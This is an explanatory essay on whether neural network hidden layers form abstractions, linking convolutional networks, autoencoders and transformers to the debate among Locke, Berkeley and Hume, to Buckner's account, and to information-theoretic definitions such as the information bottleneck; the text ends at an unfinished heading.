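# Whether Hidden Layers of Neural Networks Form Abstractions

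## Hidden layers and the claim that they form abstractions

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps. The steps fall into layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Writers on neural networks commonly say that hidden layers form abstractions, with early layers responding to edges and patches of colour and later ones to something closer to "dog". A popular explanation is that a network that has to compress a picture into a few numbers must drop the particulars and keep the general idea. Both claims may be true, but neither is clear without a definition of abstraction and a way to recognise one in a list of numbers.

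### Units, weights and training

The smallest part of a network is a unit, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is called the unit's activation. The most popular such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −2. The sum is −0.5, so the activation is 0. If the second weight were −1, the sum and the activation would both be 0.5. A layer is a set of units, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that a chain of purely linear steps collapses into a single linear step, so without the non-linear function a hundred layers could compute only what one layer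 can.

The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the most common kind of training, each example comes with the right answer, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from that answer. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many small batches of examples. The loss usually measures only the output, and nobody specifies what the hidden layers should contain, so researchers have to investigate what they do contain.

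For a given input, a layer produces one activation per unit, and this list of numbers is the layer's representation of the input. Just as three numbers locate a point in ordinary space, a thousand numbers locate a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where distance and direction still have exact meanings. Researchers can therefore ask whether two photographs of dogs land near each other, or whether the step from "red" to "blue" points the same way for every object. *What is deep learning*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives a two-dimensional example in which black and white points are scattered on a plane so that neither coordinate alone tells them apart. After a change of axes, every black point has x > 0 and every white point has x < 0. Only the description of the points has changed, but the sign of x is now enough to separate the colors. The *Nature*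 review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes hidden layers in much this way, as distorting the input space until a flat boundary can separate the categories.

### Three architectures

A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It applies filters, which are small grids of weights, at every location in the picture. *Deep Learning*, a survey by the philosopher Cameron Buckner for other philosophers, gives the example of a filter that produces a new image showing only the vertical lines in the original. A pooling unit then typically takes the largest activation in a small patch and passes on only that number, so the output stays the same if the line moves slightly within the patch. Pooling across a vertical-line filter and a horizontal-line filter likewise gives a unit that responds to a line in either orientation. Position and orientation here are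 nuisance variation, meaning differences between inputs that do not matter for the task. A representation is invariant to nuisance details if it stays the same, or nearly the same, when they change.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, so it needs no labels. The encoder turns the input x into a representation h, the decoder turns h into a reconstruction of x, and the loss measures the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Copying would be easy if every layer were as wide as the input, so designers usually put a bottleneck in the middle, a layer with fewer units than those before it. Everything the decoder uses must pass through this layer. Bengio and colleagues note that in the simplest case, with only linear units, the result is essentially principal components analysis, a much older statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data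 vary most. In an image, encoding an object's position reduces the loss just as encoding its shape does. Both points are reasons for caution when someone describes the middle of an autoencoder as the "essence" of its input.

The transformer is the design behind most language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats one version of it as the standard architecture of GPT, Gemini and Claude, while noting that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and the network carries a running vector for each token from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer adds to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)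 gives the whole update in one line:

h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and f is the output of an ordinary block of units that handles each token separately. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from their streams to the current stream, so the vector for "it" can include information about a dog mentioned three sentences earlier.

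A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, ranging from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, what a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. They still call the stream's contents "bottleneck activations" because so many units share it. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the units below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. In an autoencoder's bottleneck, the vector itself has fewer dimensions. Since the residual stream doesn't narrow in this way, narrowing can't be the reason transformers form abstractions, if they do.

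### The textbook claim

LeCun and colleagues describe deep learning as a stack of simple modules, each of which transforms the representation from the level below into one at "a higher, slightly more abstract level". With images, they write, the first layer typically detects edges at particular positions and angles. The second detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges, even when the edges shift slightly. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects as combinations of parts. They suggest a similar hierarchy for language, from sounds through syllables and words to sentences.

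LeCun and colleagues use photographs of dogs to argue that a network needs this. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white and rather wolf-like breed, can differ at almost every pixel if the poses and backgrounds differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can be nearly identical pixel by pixel. A classifier that compares a weighted sum of the raw pixels with a threshold cannot group the two Samoyeds together and separate them from the wolf. It needs a representation that responds to the small differences between dog and wolf and ignores the large differences of pose and lighting. LeCun and colleagues call this the selectivity–invariance dilemma, and they hold that each layer of a deep network makes the representation both more selective and more invariant.

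The same three researchers were still repeating the claim in their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), where features in one layer combine into "more abstract features in the next layer", though they introduced it with "We believe". *Deep Learning with Python* gives a variant, describing a deep network as a "multistage information-distillation process" from which information emerges "increasingly purified". The lecture describes layers that combine features, whereas the textbook describes layers that filter information out. Combining features need not discard anything, as when a wheel detector is made out of curve detectors. A network could do either without the other, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

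The claim also risks being true by definition. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), a paper about learning in brains and machines, reserves the term "high-level abstraction" for concepts that only a deep structure can compute efficiently. This definition ties abstraction to depth regardless of what experiments find. Bengio and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that deep architectures "can potentially lead" to more abstract features, and they explained "abstract" partly as invariance to most local changes in the input. They also observed that pooling builds in some of this invariance by hand. When a convolutional network ignores a small shift in a dog's position, this is therefore partly due to the pooling units an engineer included rather than to learning.

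Even on a looser reading, the claim that deeper layers are more abstract needs qualifying. Doimo (2025), in the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, tracked how photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cluster together in successive layers. In ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, the category clusters did not form gradually. By layer 34 the images formed a single cluster, which split into animals and objects around layer 97. Clusters for the final categories appeared only around layer 140, close to the output. In Image GPT, a transformer trained on images without labels, images of the same category were instead neighbours in the middle of the network. This difference makes sense because a classifier has to output a category, whereas a generative model's last layers have to represent detail again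 to produce pixels. Depth alone looks like a poor guide to abstraction, and distance from the output may matter as much as distance from the input. But clustering by category is only one sign of abstraction, and it does not show what the network does with the clusters.

### Why people want the claim to be true

Much of the interest in this claim comes from interpretability, the effort to work out what trained networks compute internally. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their practical motive is that people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training. If a hidden layer holds general concepts, researchers have something definite to search for. For example, if a language model had a single internal marker for fraud, engineers could find it, monitor it while the model runs, and change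 the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening it, which is known as steering.

All of this depends on the marker being general. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) notes that many methods for detecting concepts and for steering assume that a concept corresponds to a consistent direction in the space of activations. If fraud in emails had one direction and fraud in spreadsheets another, a monitor built from emails could miss fraud in spreadsheets entirely, and its performance on emails would not reveal the failure.

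### Squares and circles

In a toy example, each picture shows one shape, a square or a circle, in red or blue, at one of eight positions. There are 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 such pictures, so identifying one takes five bits, or five yes-or-no answers: one for shape, one for colour and three for position. Yang and colleagues build their theory on the same four combinations of shape and colour, and the positions add a kind of variation common in real photographs. For a network trained to name the shape, colour and position are nuisance variation, but shape would be a nuisance if the task were to name the colour.

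Omitting detail is easy, so it is weak evidence by itself that a hidden layer has formed an abstraction. If a red square produces the same activations at all eight positions, the layer omits position. But a layer that produces the same activations for all 32 pictures also omits position, along with everything else, and nobody would call the result an abstraction of a square.

Whether the layer keeps what matters is a separate question, and a layer that merely copied the raw pixels would pass that test, because the pixels already contain the shape. Bengio and colleagues draw a related distinction between learning invariant features and disentangling, which means giving each factor its own separable part of the representation. They say the two differ in how much information survives. Because one rarely knows in advance which details a later task will need, they recommend separating as many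 factors as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical". For the 32 pictures, this would mean a layer with some units for shape, others for colour and others for position. Such a layer could be considered less abstract than one that keeps only shape, because it omits nothing, or more abstract, because it separates the factors. The answer depends on what "abstract" means, and philosophers have used the word in several senses.

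A network can classify shapes correctly without representing shape in a general way. For example, a hidden layer could have 32 units, each active for exactly one picture, with the output layer giving a positive weight to the 16 units for squares and a negative weight to the 16 for circles. This network classifies every picture correctly, and anyone who inspects the hidden layer can recover the shape, but the network amounts to a list of 32 separate facts. If training omits the red square at position eight, the unit for that picture never acquires a useful weight, so the network can do no better than chance on it. A network with one unit that is active for any square, whatever its colour or position, would classify the missing picture correctly without having been trained on it.

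Even finding such a unit wouldn't quite settle the question, because the later layers might give it a weight of zero and reach the answer by some other route. The general concept would then be present in the layer but play no part in what the network does. The network could score perfectly on the 32 pictures whether or not it uses the unit, so someone has to change the unit's activation and see whether the answer changes.

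## What philosophers have meant by abstraction

A unit in a neural network can be active for any square, whatever its colour or position. Philosophers found this kind of generality hard to describe long before neural networks existed. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690), asked what a person has in mind when thinking of triangles in general. Every triangle anyone has seen had particular angles and side lengths, but the general idea has to cover them all. Locke concluded that it must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene (with three unequal sides), but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley and David Hume replied that nobody has such an idea. Much of the current disagreement about calling hidden layers abstract was already present in their dispute with Locke.

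### Leaving things out

Elsewhere in the same book, Locke gives a simpler account. A child starts with ideas of particular people, such as her nurse and her mother. She notices that many other people resemble them, and she forms the idea "man" by leaving out what is peculiar to each person and keeping what they all share. If she then leaves out human shape but keeps life, sense and spontaneous motion, she gets "animal". Leaving out more gives "living thing", then "body", then "substance" and finally "being". Each idea in the series is a part of the more specific ideas before it.

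Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), calls this abstraction as subtraction, a label he takes from the philosopher Christopher Gauker. The popular explanation of the autoencoder relies on the same idea, that a network forced to discard information discards the particulars. One problem with this account is that it sets no limit on how much to subtract. "Being", the most abstract idea in Locke's series, conveys almost nothing about the things it covers. Its counterpart in a network would be a layer that gives the same activations for all 32 pictures of squares and circles.

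Another problem is that some details can't be removed. Hume pointed out in *Of abstract ideas* (1739), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that the precise length of a line is not separate from the line, so removing the length would leave no line. Similarly, nobody can picture a triangle and then remove the size of its angles.

This argument works well against mental pictures, which is what Hume thought ideas were, but it has much less force against hidden layers. A unit with an activation of 0.5 has no angles, and it could be active for every triangle. Hume's point is still a reason not to expect a network's general triangle to look like anything if someone tries to draw it.

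### Letting one example stand for the rest

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley mocked Locke's general idea of a triangle. He doubted that two children must have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies" before they can chat about their sugar-plums and rattles. In his own account, a geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws a particular line, black and an inch long. The line represents all lines because the proof doesn't use its colour or length. Similarly, someone may prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles while looking at a right-angled isosceles triangle. The proof holds for other triangles because none of its steps mentions the right angle or the equal sides.

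In a passage added in 1734, Berkeley allowed that a person can consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to its particular angles. He still denied that this produces a separate, abstract idea. But he conceded much of what Locke needed, since attending to some features and ignoring others is a kind of leaving features out.

Hume accepted Berkeley's view and added a psychological mechanism, which he called custom. The word "triangle" brings one triangle to mind, perhaps an equilateral one, and makes us ready to recall others. If someone then asserts that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, we recall scalene and isosceles triangles, which show that this is false. The same image of a small equilateral triangle can serve for "figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle", but each word makes us ready to recall a different set of further examples.

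If Berkeley and Hume are right, inspecting a hidden layer on its own cannot show whether its contents are general, because that depends on how later layers process them. Two networks could have identical activations for a red square at some layer, while one network's later layers treat those activations as "square" and the other's treat them as "this particular picture".

Neither philosopher explained how the mind finds the right examples. Hume attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" that nobody could explain, and Buckner titled his paper in reply to him.

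### Invariance and composition

Mathematicians often define a general property by what leaves it unchanged. A property f is invariant under a set of transformations if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every transformation T in the set and every object x. Sliding or rotating a triangle preserves its side lengths and angles. Enlarging it preserves the angles but not the lengths. Stretching it in one direction can change both, but the figure still has three straight sides. As the set of transformations grows, fewer properties remain invariant, so the ones that do are in a clear sense more abstract. Buckner gives two examples from outside geometry. The number of things in a collection is the same in whatever order one counts them, and a valid form of argument stays valid whatever it is about.

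This definition improves on plain subtraction by stating exactly which differences to ignore. Somebody still has to choose the transformations, and the right choice depends on the task. A photograph of a chair still shows a chair when rotated, but a handwritten 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9. Invariance also cannot be the whole of abstraction, because a constant f, which gives the same value for every object, satisfies the equation for any set of transformations.

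General ideas might instead come from combining simpler features. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou suggested, in defence of Locke, that three line detectors joined to three corner detectors could represent a generic triangle. This resembles the claim by LeCun and colleagues that later layers combine edges into motifs and motifs into parts. Buckner lists composition as a further kind of abstraction but attaches little importance to it, because older networks with only three layers can also combine features. A triangle's lines can be any length and its corners can be anywhere, so the line and corner detectors must already tolerate a lot of variation before they can form a triangle detector.

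### Whether there is an essence to find

People who say that a bottleneck layer captures the "essence" of an input seldom say which kind of essence they mean. Locke distinguished a thing's real essence, the inner constitution that produces its properties, from its nominal essence, the abstract idea that people attach to a name and use to decide what the name applies to. The two coincide for a triangle, since a space enclosed by three lines is both what the word means and what all the properties of triangles follow from. They differ for gold, which people in Locke's time identified by its colour, weight and behaviour when heated, without knowing the inner constitution responsible for these properties. Chemists now know that gold atoms are those with 79 protons in the nucleus.

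Locke thought that nature makes many things alike but that human understanding sorts them under names. A network trained on labelled photographs learns the labellers' sorting, so at best it finds what Locke called a nominal essence, the abstract idea that a name stands for. If the labellers had called pyrite "gold", the network would have learned features that cover both minerals, and nothing in training would have corrected it.

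Many everyday words may not pick out an essence, if an essence has to be a set of features shared by everything the word applies to. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked his readers to look for something common to board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall. He found overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch added experimental evidence that membership in everyday categories is a matter of degree. For example, people readily judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

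Chairs are a similar case. Most have four legs, but an office chair has a single column and a beanbag chair has no legs at all. Being for sitting on doesn't define them either, because benches and stools are also for sitting on, and nobody can sit on a chair in a doll's house. Subtracting every difference among chairs is likely to leave very little, and what remains will probably fit many things that are not chairs. This is a serious problem for subtraction and strict invariance as accounts of abstraction. A network that recognises chairs presumably relies on many partly overlapping features, so there may be no single feature shared by all chairs for a researcher to find.

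### Omitting and misdescribing

Philosophers of science distinguish abstraction, which leaves details out, from idealization, which assumes something false. A physicist who calculates how a ball falls without mentioning its colour is abstracting, and everything in the calculation can still be true. Assuming that there is no air is an idealization, false but often useful.

An autoencoder can omit a property from its bottleneck and misrepresent that property in its output. Suppose the bottleneck is too small to record whether a square is red or blue. The decoder still has to give the square some colour. If the loss is the squared error in each pixel and the two colours are equally common, the average of the two minimises the expected loss, so the decoder makes every square purple. A blurred or averaged reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of a general idea, since a purple square is as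 particular as a red one.

The same distinction helps interpret Locke's general idea of a triangle. Berkeley took Locke to be describing a figure with contradictory properties, which would misdescribe every triangle. On a more charitable reading, the idea doesn't specify the angles.

### Buckner's argument about convolutional networks

Buckner thinks that convolutional networks show how Locke could have been right. He starts with a space in which each point is one perceived picture and similar-looking pictures are close together. A category such as "chair" occupies a region of this space, which he calls a manifold. Nuisance variation, such as a change in viewpoint, gives these regions awkward shapes, so a chair seen from the front may be further from the same chair seen from above than from a table seen from the front. Buckner borrows the neuroscientists DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust's comparison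 of the regions for different categories to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. Recognising chairs then requires a series of transformations that unfold the sheets until a flat boundary can separate them.

He requires only that triangles end up closer to each other than to the squares and rhombuses they might otherwise resemble, rather than strictly invariant. Stretches, shears, rotations and shifts can turn any triangle into any other, because such a transformation of the plane has six adjustable numbers and the three corners of a triangle have six coordinates, but recognising triangles doesn't require making them identical. Requiring only closeness also suits chairs, which can lie near each other in the transformed space without sharing any one feature.

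Convolutional filters paired with pooling units do the unfolding. If four filters respond to a short line with 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0.2, the pooling unit passes on the largest value, 0.9. If the line moves so that the third filter gives 0.9 and the others give little, the output is still 0.9. Buckner argues that this is the mechanism for "leaving out" that Locke and his successors never supplied. The next layer's filters work on the pooled responses, so they can detect angles without handling every possible placement of a line. Later layers can detect whole figures in the same way.

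This design comes from biology. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one position, while others respond to the same edge over a range of positions. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima imitated the two types of cell in a network called the Neocognitron, which stacked several pairs of layers. In modern networks, training adjusts the filters and so determines which variations the pooling units ignore.

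Buckner draws from this a definition of abstraction that allows for degrees. One representation is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that those tasks require a classifier to overcome. The reference to tasks rules out the layer that responds identically to all 32 pictures, since that layer tolerates every variation but cannot tell squares from circles.

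As evidence, Buckner cites a 2012 collection of 11,530 photographs with 20 kinds of object, in which chairs were the hardest to identify. Several convolutional networks labelled them with 50 to 70 percent accuracy, which was impressive at the time. He also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its networks won 85 percent of games against Pachi, one of the strongest earlier programs, even with the search through future moves switched off. Go players speak of "influence" and "connection" between stones, patterns that mostly survive rotation and small shifts, so the example suggests that the method works beyond photographs. Both results show that the networks coped with a great deal of variation, but not that they did so by unfolding categories in the way Buckner describes, since a network might also recognise a chair partly from the dining table next to it.

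The last step is to explain Hume's "magical faculty" for calling up particular examples of a category. If a network retains each picture's position within the unfolded region for "chair", then running the transformations backwards should produce a picture of a particular chair, seen from a particular angle. Researchers have built networks that generate chairs in many poses, including chairs intermediate between two known designs. Hume's move from categories to examples would then be the reverse of Locke's move from examples to categories.

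This is the weakest step in the argument. Pooling discards the information about which filter gave the largest response, so nobody can reverse it exactly. Buckner admits this and lists remedies, such as assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar contrast or adding generative layers and training them separately. But a separately trained generator may learn its own way of making chairs rather than reverse the classifier's transformations. Buckner also praises pooling for leaving out position, yet his argument relies on position surviving. He replies that Hong and colleagues (2016) found that position and similar details can be easier to read from the deepest layers than from earlier ones. If so, abstraction in his sense mostly rearranges information so that nuisance details no longer get in the way, and "subtraction" is a misleading name for it.

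### What Buckner leaves out, and what the book adds

Buckner does not claim that his reading of Locke, Berkeley and Hume is the best historical one, or that convolutional networks are a route to general intelligence. He discusses how a single system groups things, and sets aside concepts in the sense of the logician Gottlob Frege, which different thinkers share and which have objective standards of correctness. He also does not say that the networks start as blank slates, since an engineer builds in the assumption that exact position rarely matters. He leaves open whether such a network could find properties like number or logical validity without extra components.

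He also grants that a network with a single hidden layer could in principle approximate any continuous function, given enough units. The advantage of convolution, pooling and depth is efficiency. In one textbook calculation he cites, detecting edges by convolution takes roughly 60,000 times less computation than detecting them with a fully connected network.

The argument depends on pooling, and most transformers have no pooling units between their layers, so it does not automatically apply to them. The definition still applies, because we can ask how tolerant a transformer's representations are without knowing what makes them tolerant.

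Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) places this account within a larger defence of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from sensory experience. Abstraction in perception is now one faculty among several, including memory, imagination, attention and social cognition. Buckner proposes that a mind could consist of such general-purpose faculties, each learning from experience, and calls this proposal DoGMA, for "Domain General Modular Architecture". In the book, imagination produces the examples, and networks that generate images serve as its model. The book's argument therefore relies less on reversing a classifier than the 2018 argument did.

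### Does noticing a common feature require the concept?

The British philosopher Peter Geach rejected theories that start with attention to shared features, which he called abstractionism. He held that nobody acquires any concept in this way. To pick out redness as the feature that several objects have in common, a person must already be able to tell it from all the others they share, such as being coloured or being visible. That ability looks very much like having the concept of red. Geach illustrated the difficulty by comparing "red" with "coloured". The two concepts differ, but a red glass does not have redness and being coloured as two separate features that a person could choose between.

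A network can avoid the circularity because nothing in its training corresponds to noticing. In the example of squares and circles, a unit's random starting weights may make it respond slightly more to some squares than to circles, and training can build on that difference until the unit responds to all the squares, without anything having to single out squareness in advance. The same process can produce one unit for "red" and another for "coloured" if the tasks require both.

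Geach could answer that the labels came from people who already had the concepts. This is a fair point about networks trained on labels, and it resembles the point about nominal essences. It has less force against networks trained without labels, such as Image GPT. Doimo found that pictures of the same category were close together in that network's middle layers.

Two parts of Geach's case survive the reply. First, he argued that abstractionism cannot account for "not", "or" and "every", because no feature of experience corresponds to them, and he made similar arguments about numbers and relations. Tolerance of nuisance variation doesn't obviously help here, because it is hard to say which differences between pictures one would have to ignore to be left with "not". Second, Geach held that a concept is an ability that people exercise in making judgments and express mainly in the intelligent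 use of words. A unit that detects squares has no such ability by itself, although it might be part of a system that does.

### Regress and circularity

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's view that convolutional networks implement the empiricists' theory of abstraction, and concludes that the networks inherit the theory's defects. Lopes takes the argument from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and supports it with ideas from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Jerry Fodor.

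A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. Something must make the first a resemblance in colour and the second a resemblance in shape. A theory that starts only with similarities can describe the first resemblance only as similar to earlier resemblances among red things. The same question then arises about those, and so on without end. Husserl objected that every object belongs to many "circles of similars" and that such a theory cannot distinguish between them.

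Lopes's closely related charge of circularity starts from the premise that a concept must have the same content each time someone uses it. Logic depends on this, since "all squares have four sides" and "this is a square" imply "this has four sides" only if "square" means the same in both sentences. Networks build their contents from similarity, but two things are similar only in some respect, which must be the same for both. Similarity therefore presupposes the identity it was supposed to explain. In Quine's terms, a network that groups things by likeness deals only in "half-entities". Lopes illustrates this by quoting Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who say that a network can recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter as a category of similar pictures without any idea of Jeter as an individual person.

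Buckner's reply is that he never claimed to explain concepts of this kind. Lopes answers that deep learning textbooks do describe networks as learning concepts and recognising the identity of objects, so someone needs to provide an explanation.

A better reply to the regress is that, in a trained network, the respect in which two inputs are similar need not come from a further comparison. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x for each input x, and the result is high for red things. Two pictures are alike in that respect when their values of w·x are close. The respect is the same for both pictures because the weights w are the same, and the regress stops there. Lopes could object that fixed weights guarantee the same measurement but not the same meaning, since the unit might respond to warm lighting as well as to red surfaces. That is true, but researchers can find out by experiment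 what a unit responds to.

Hume also gives a reason to doubt that every similarity depends on something identical. In a note to his discussion of abstract ideas, he observes that blue is more like green than like scarlet, although simple colours have no parts to share. If resemblance can be basic in this way, a central premise of the circularity argument needs more support than Lopes gives it.

Lopes proposes a hybrid theory to meet the remaining demand that thoughts be usable in logic. A statistical learner, such as a convolutional network, gets closer to a category until it settles into a stable state, which triggers a symbol in a "language of thought", Fodor's name for an inner code with its own grammar. Lopes acknowledges that a modeller could instead accept the arguments and drop the logical requirements, and thinks some will do so partly because deep learning has succeeded. The hybrid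 theory is a substantial concession, however, because if graded similarities can lead a network into one of several distinct stable states, the network already has something discrete that can recur. It may still lack a way to combine such states according to rules.

### Whether networks can combine what they abstract

*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2025 commentary on Buckner's book based on a discussion of it the year before, is mainly about combination, but its first objection concerns association. Fodor had asked how, on Hume's theory, the thought of a bell could lead to the thought of food, since the idea of a bell contains no record of past meals. Buckner's answer uses networks that produce new images of a learned category. The commentary objects that going from the category "bell" to a picture of a bell is different from going from "bell" to "food". The objection seems right,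 but there is another answer to Fodor, and a footnote in the commentary points towards it by noting that he saw a large difference between Hume's theory and modern ones. Training changes the weights of a network's connections, so the activations for "bell" can lead to those for "food" without themselves containing a record of past meals.

The second complaint is about combining ideas. Anyone who understands "cube behind sphere" also understands "sphere behind cube". The commentary cites Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, who tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. On simple phrases such as "red cube", CLIP was right more than 92 percent of the time, even for combinations held out of training. With two objects, as in "red cube and blue sphere", it was right 31.4 percent of the time on new combinations. On spatial relations such as "cube behind cylinder", it scored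 26.8 percent on the training examples and zero on new ones. Conwell and Ullman asked people whether pictures by the image generator DALL-E 2 matched prompts about relations between objects, and on average they said yes only 22.2 percent of the time.

The models in these experiments date from 2021 and 2022, so the figures do not show what current systems can do or establish that neural networks in general cannot combine ideas. A defender of Buckner can also point out that the book assigns combination to a different faculty from perceptual abstraction. Even so, the results distinguish two abilities that are easy to confuse. CLIP evidently had information about redness and about cubes that extended to new cases, but it could not reliably keep track of which object was red. A representation can therefore be general in one way and still be of limited use to later processing.

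### Four criteria

The philosophers' accounts suggest four things to look for in a hidden layer, and a layer can have some of them without the others.

One sense of abstraction is simplification, which Locke's series from "man" to "being" describes. A representation simplifies if it contains less detail than the input, and mathematicians have several ways of measuring how much less. The layer that treats all 32 pictures alike simplifies more than any useful layer could, so simplification alone is weak evidence that a layer has formed an abstraction.

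The layer should also keep the differences that a task depends on and drop, or at least separate, those the task doesn't need. Applying this criterion requires naming the task, because ignoring rotation helps in recognizing chairs but leads to confusing 6 with 9.

A network's ability to generalize to new cases corresponds to the readiness to recall other triangles that Hume described. The layer should treat a square missing from the training data as it treats other squares, which the layer with one unit for each picture cannot do. Testing for this ability requires examples that differ from the training data in a known way.

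The most demanding criterion is that further processing must use the representation as general. Berkeley's inch-long line stands for all lines because the proof does not depend on its length. Similarly, a network uses a representation of squareness as general if its later layers receive the same signal for red and blue squares and process it in the same way. Shea, in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as trained to have a large set of input–output dispositions. Such a set could be correct for every square without any processing step common to all squares. If there is a common step, altering it should change the output in the same way for squares of every colour and position.

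## Mathematical definitions of simplicity and essence

In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher wrote that a statistic (any quantity calculated from data) "should summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) quotes this remark when introducing sufficient statistics. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it meets Fisher's standard, and minimal sufficient if it also contains nothing unnecessary. Minimal sufficiency is a natural starting point for defining mathematically what it means for a hidden layer to keep the essence of its input, because it requires keeping what a task depends on and leaving out other detail.

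### Sufficient and minimal sufficient summaries

Suppose X is the input, Y is what someone wants to know about it, and T is a summary computed from X. T is sufficient for Y if a person who knows T would learn nothing more about Y by looking at X itself. The condition is easier to use in terms of mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the number of bits that knowing A gives on average about B. T is sufficient when

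I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

With all 32 pictures of squares and circles equally likely, X carries 5 bits. If Y is the shape, then I(X;Y) is 1 bit. The shape alone is a sufficient summary, but so are the shape and colour together, and so is the whole picture. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that T = X is always sufficient, so the definition also needs a condition of minimality. A sufficient summary is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient summary. The shape is minimal because one can work it out from the shape and colour, or from the whole picture. It keeps 1 of the 5 bits and sorts the pictures into two groups of 16. The layer that copies the pixels is sufficient but not minimal, and the layer that treats all 32 pictures alike isn't sufficient.

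Now let the label be "shape XOR colour", which is 0 for red squares and blue circles and 1 for blue squares and red circles. The minimal sufficient summary again keeps 1 bit, but this bit carries no information about shape, since eight of the 16 pictures with label 0 are squares and eight are circles. A network that kept only this bit would predict the label perfectly but identify shapes no better than chance. What is essential therefore depends on the task, and the mathematics does not favour "square" over "red square or blue circle". An autoencoder's target is its input (Y = X), so its minimal sufficient summary keeps all 5 bits, including position.

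Minimal sufficiency is also too strict for most real data. It merges two inputs only if they give exactly the same probabilities for Y. If people mistook squares for circles 1 percent of the time at one position and 1.1 percent of the time at another, the summary would have to distinguish the two positions. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes exact minimal sufficient statistics as limited to special distributions and presents the information bottleneck as the response to this problem.

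### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from the compression of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and loses none of the words. The standard theory of lossy compression can't explain why the transcript is a good summary unless someone first specifies how bad each possible error is, which amounts to choosing the important features by hand. Tishby and colleagues proposed to name a second variable Y instead, and to choose the summary T that minimizes

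I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about the input, and the second subtracts β for each bit that T keeps about Y. At β = 0, the best summary sends every input to the same point, and larger values of β allow more detail.

Lower scores are better. With shape as Y and β = 3, a blank summary of the 32 pictures scores 0. Recording only the shape scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is the lowest score any summary can achieve. Recording shape and colour scores 2 − 3 = −1, recording the whole picture scores 5 − 3 = 2, and recording only the position scores 3. At β = 0.5, the blank summary is best, because a bit about shape adds 1 to the score and subtracts only 0.5.

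Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best summary. It assigns an input x to a group t with probability proportional to

p(t) × exp(−β D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the probabilities of Y given x with the probabilities of Y given the group. Inputs therefore belong together when they have similar implications for Y, however different they look. With species as Y, the two Samoyeds belong together and the white wolf belongs elsewhere.

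Relevance still depends on the task, and Tishby and colleagues didn't intend otherwise. For speech, Y could be the words or the speaker's identity, and they write that this choice determines which features are relevant. Their position resembles Buckner's in this respect. Defining relevance this way is reasonable for a network trained on labels, where the labels supply Y, but it is much less helpful to someone who has no particular question about a picture and says that a layer has found its essence.

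### The same bits in a different format

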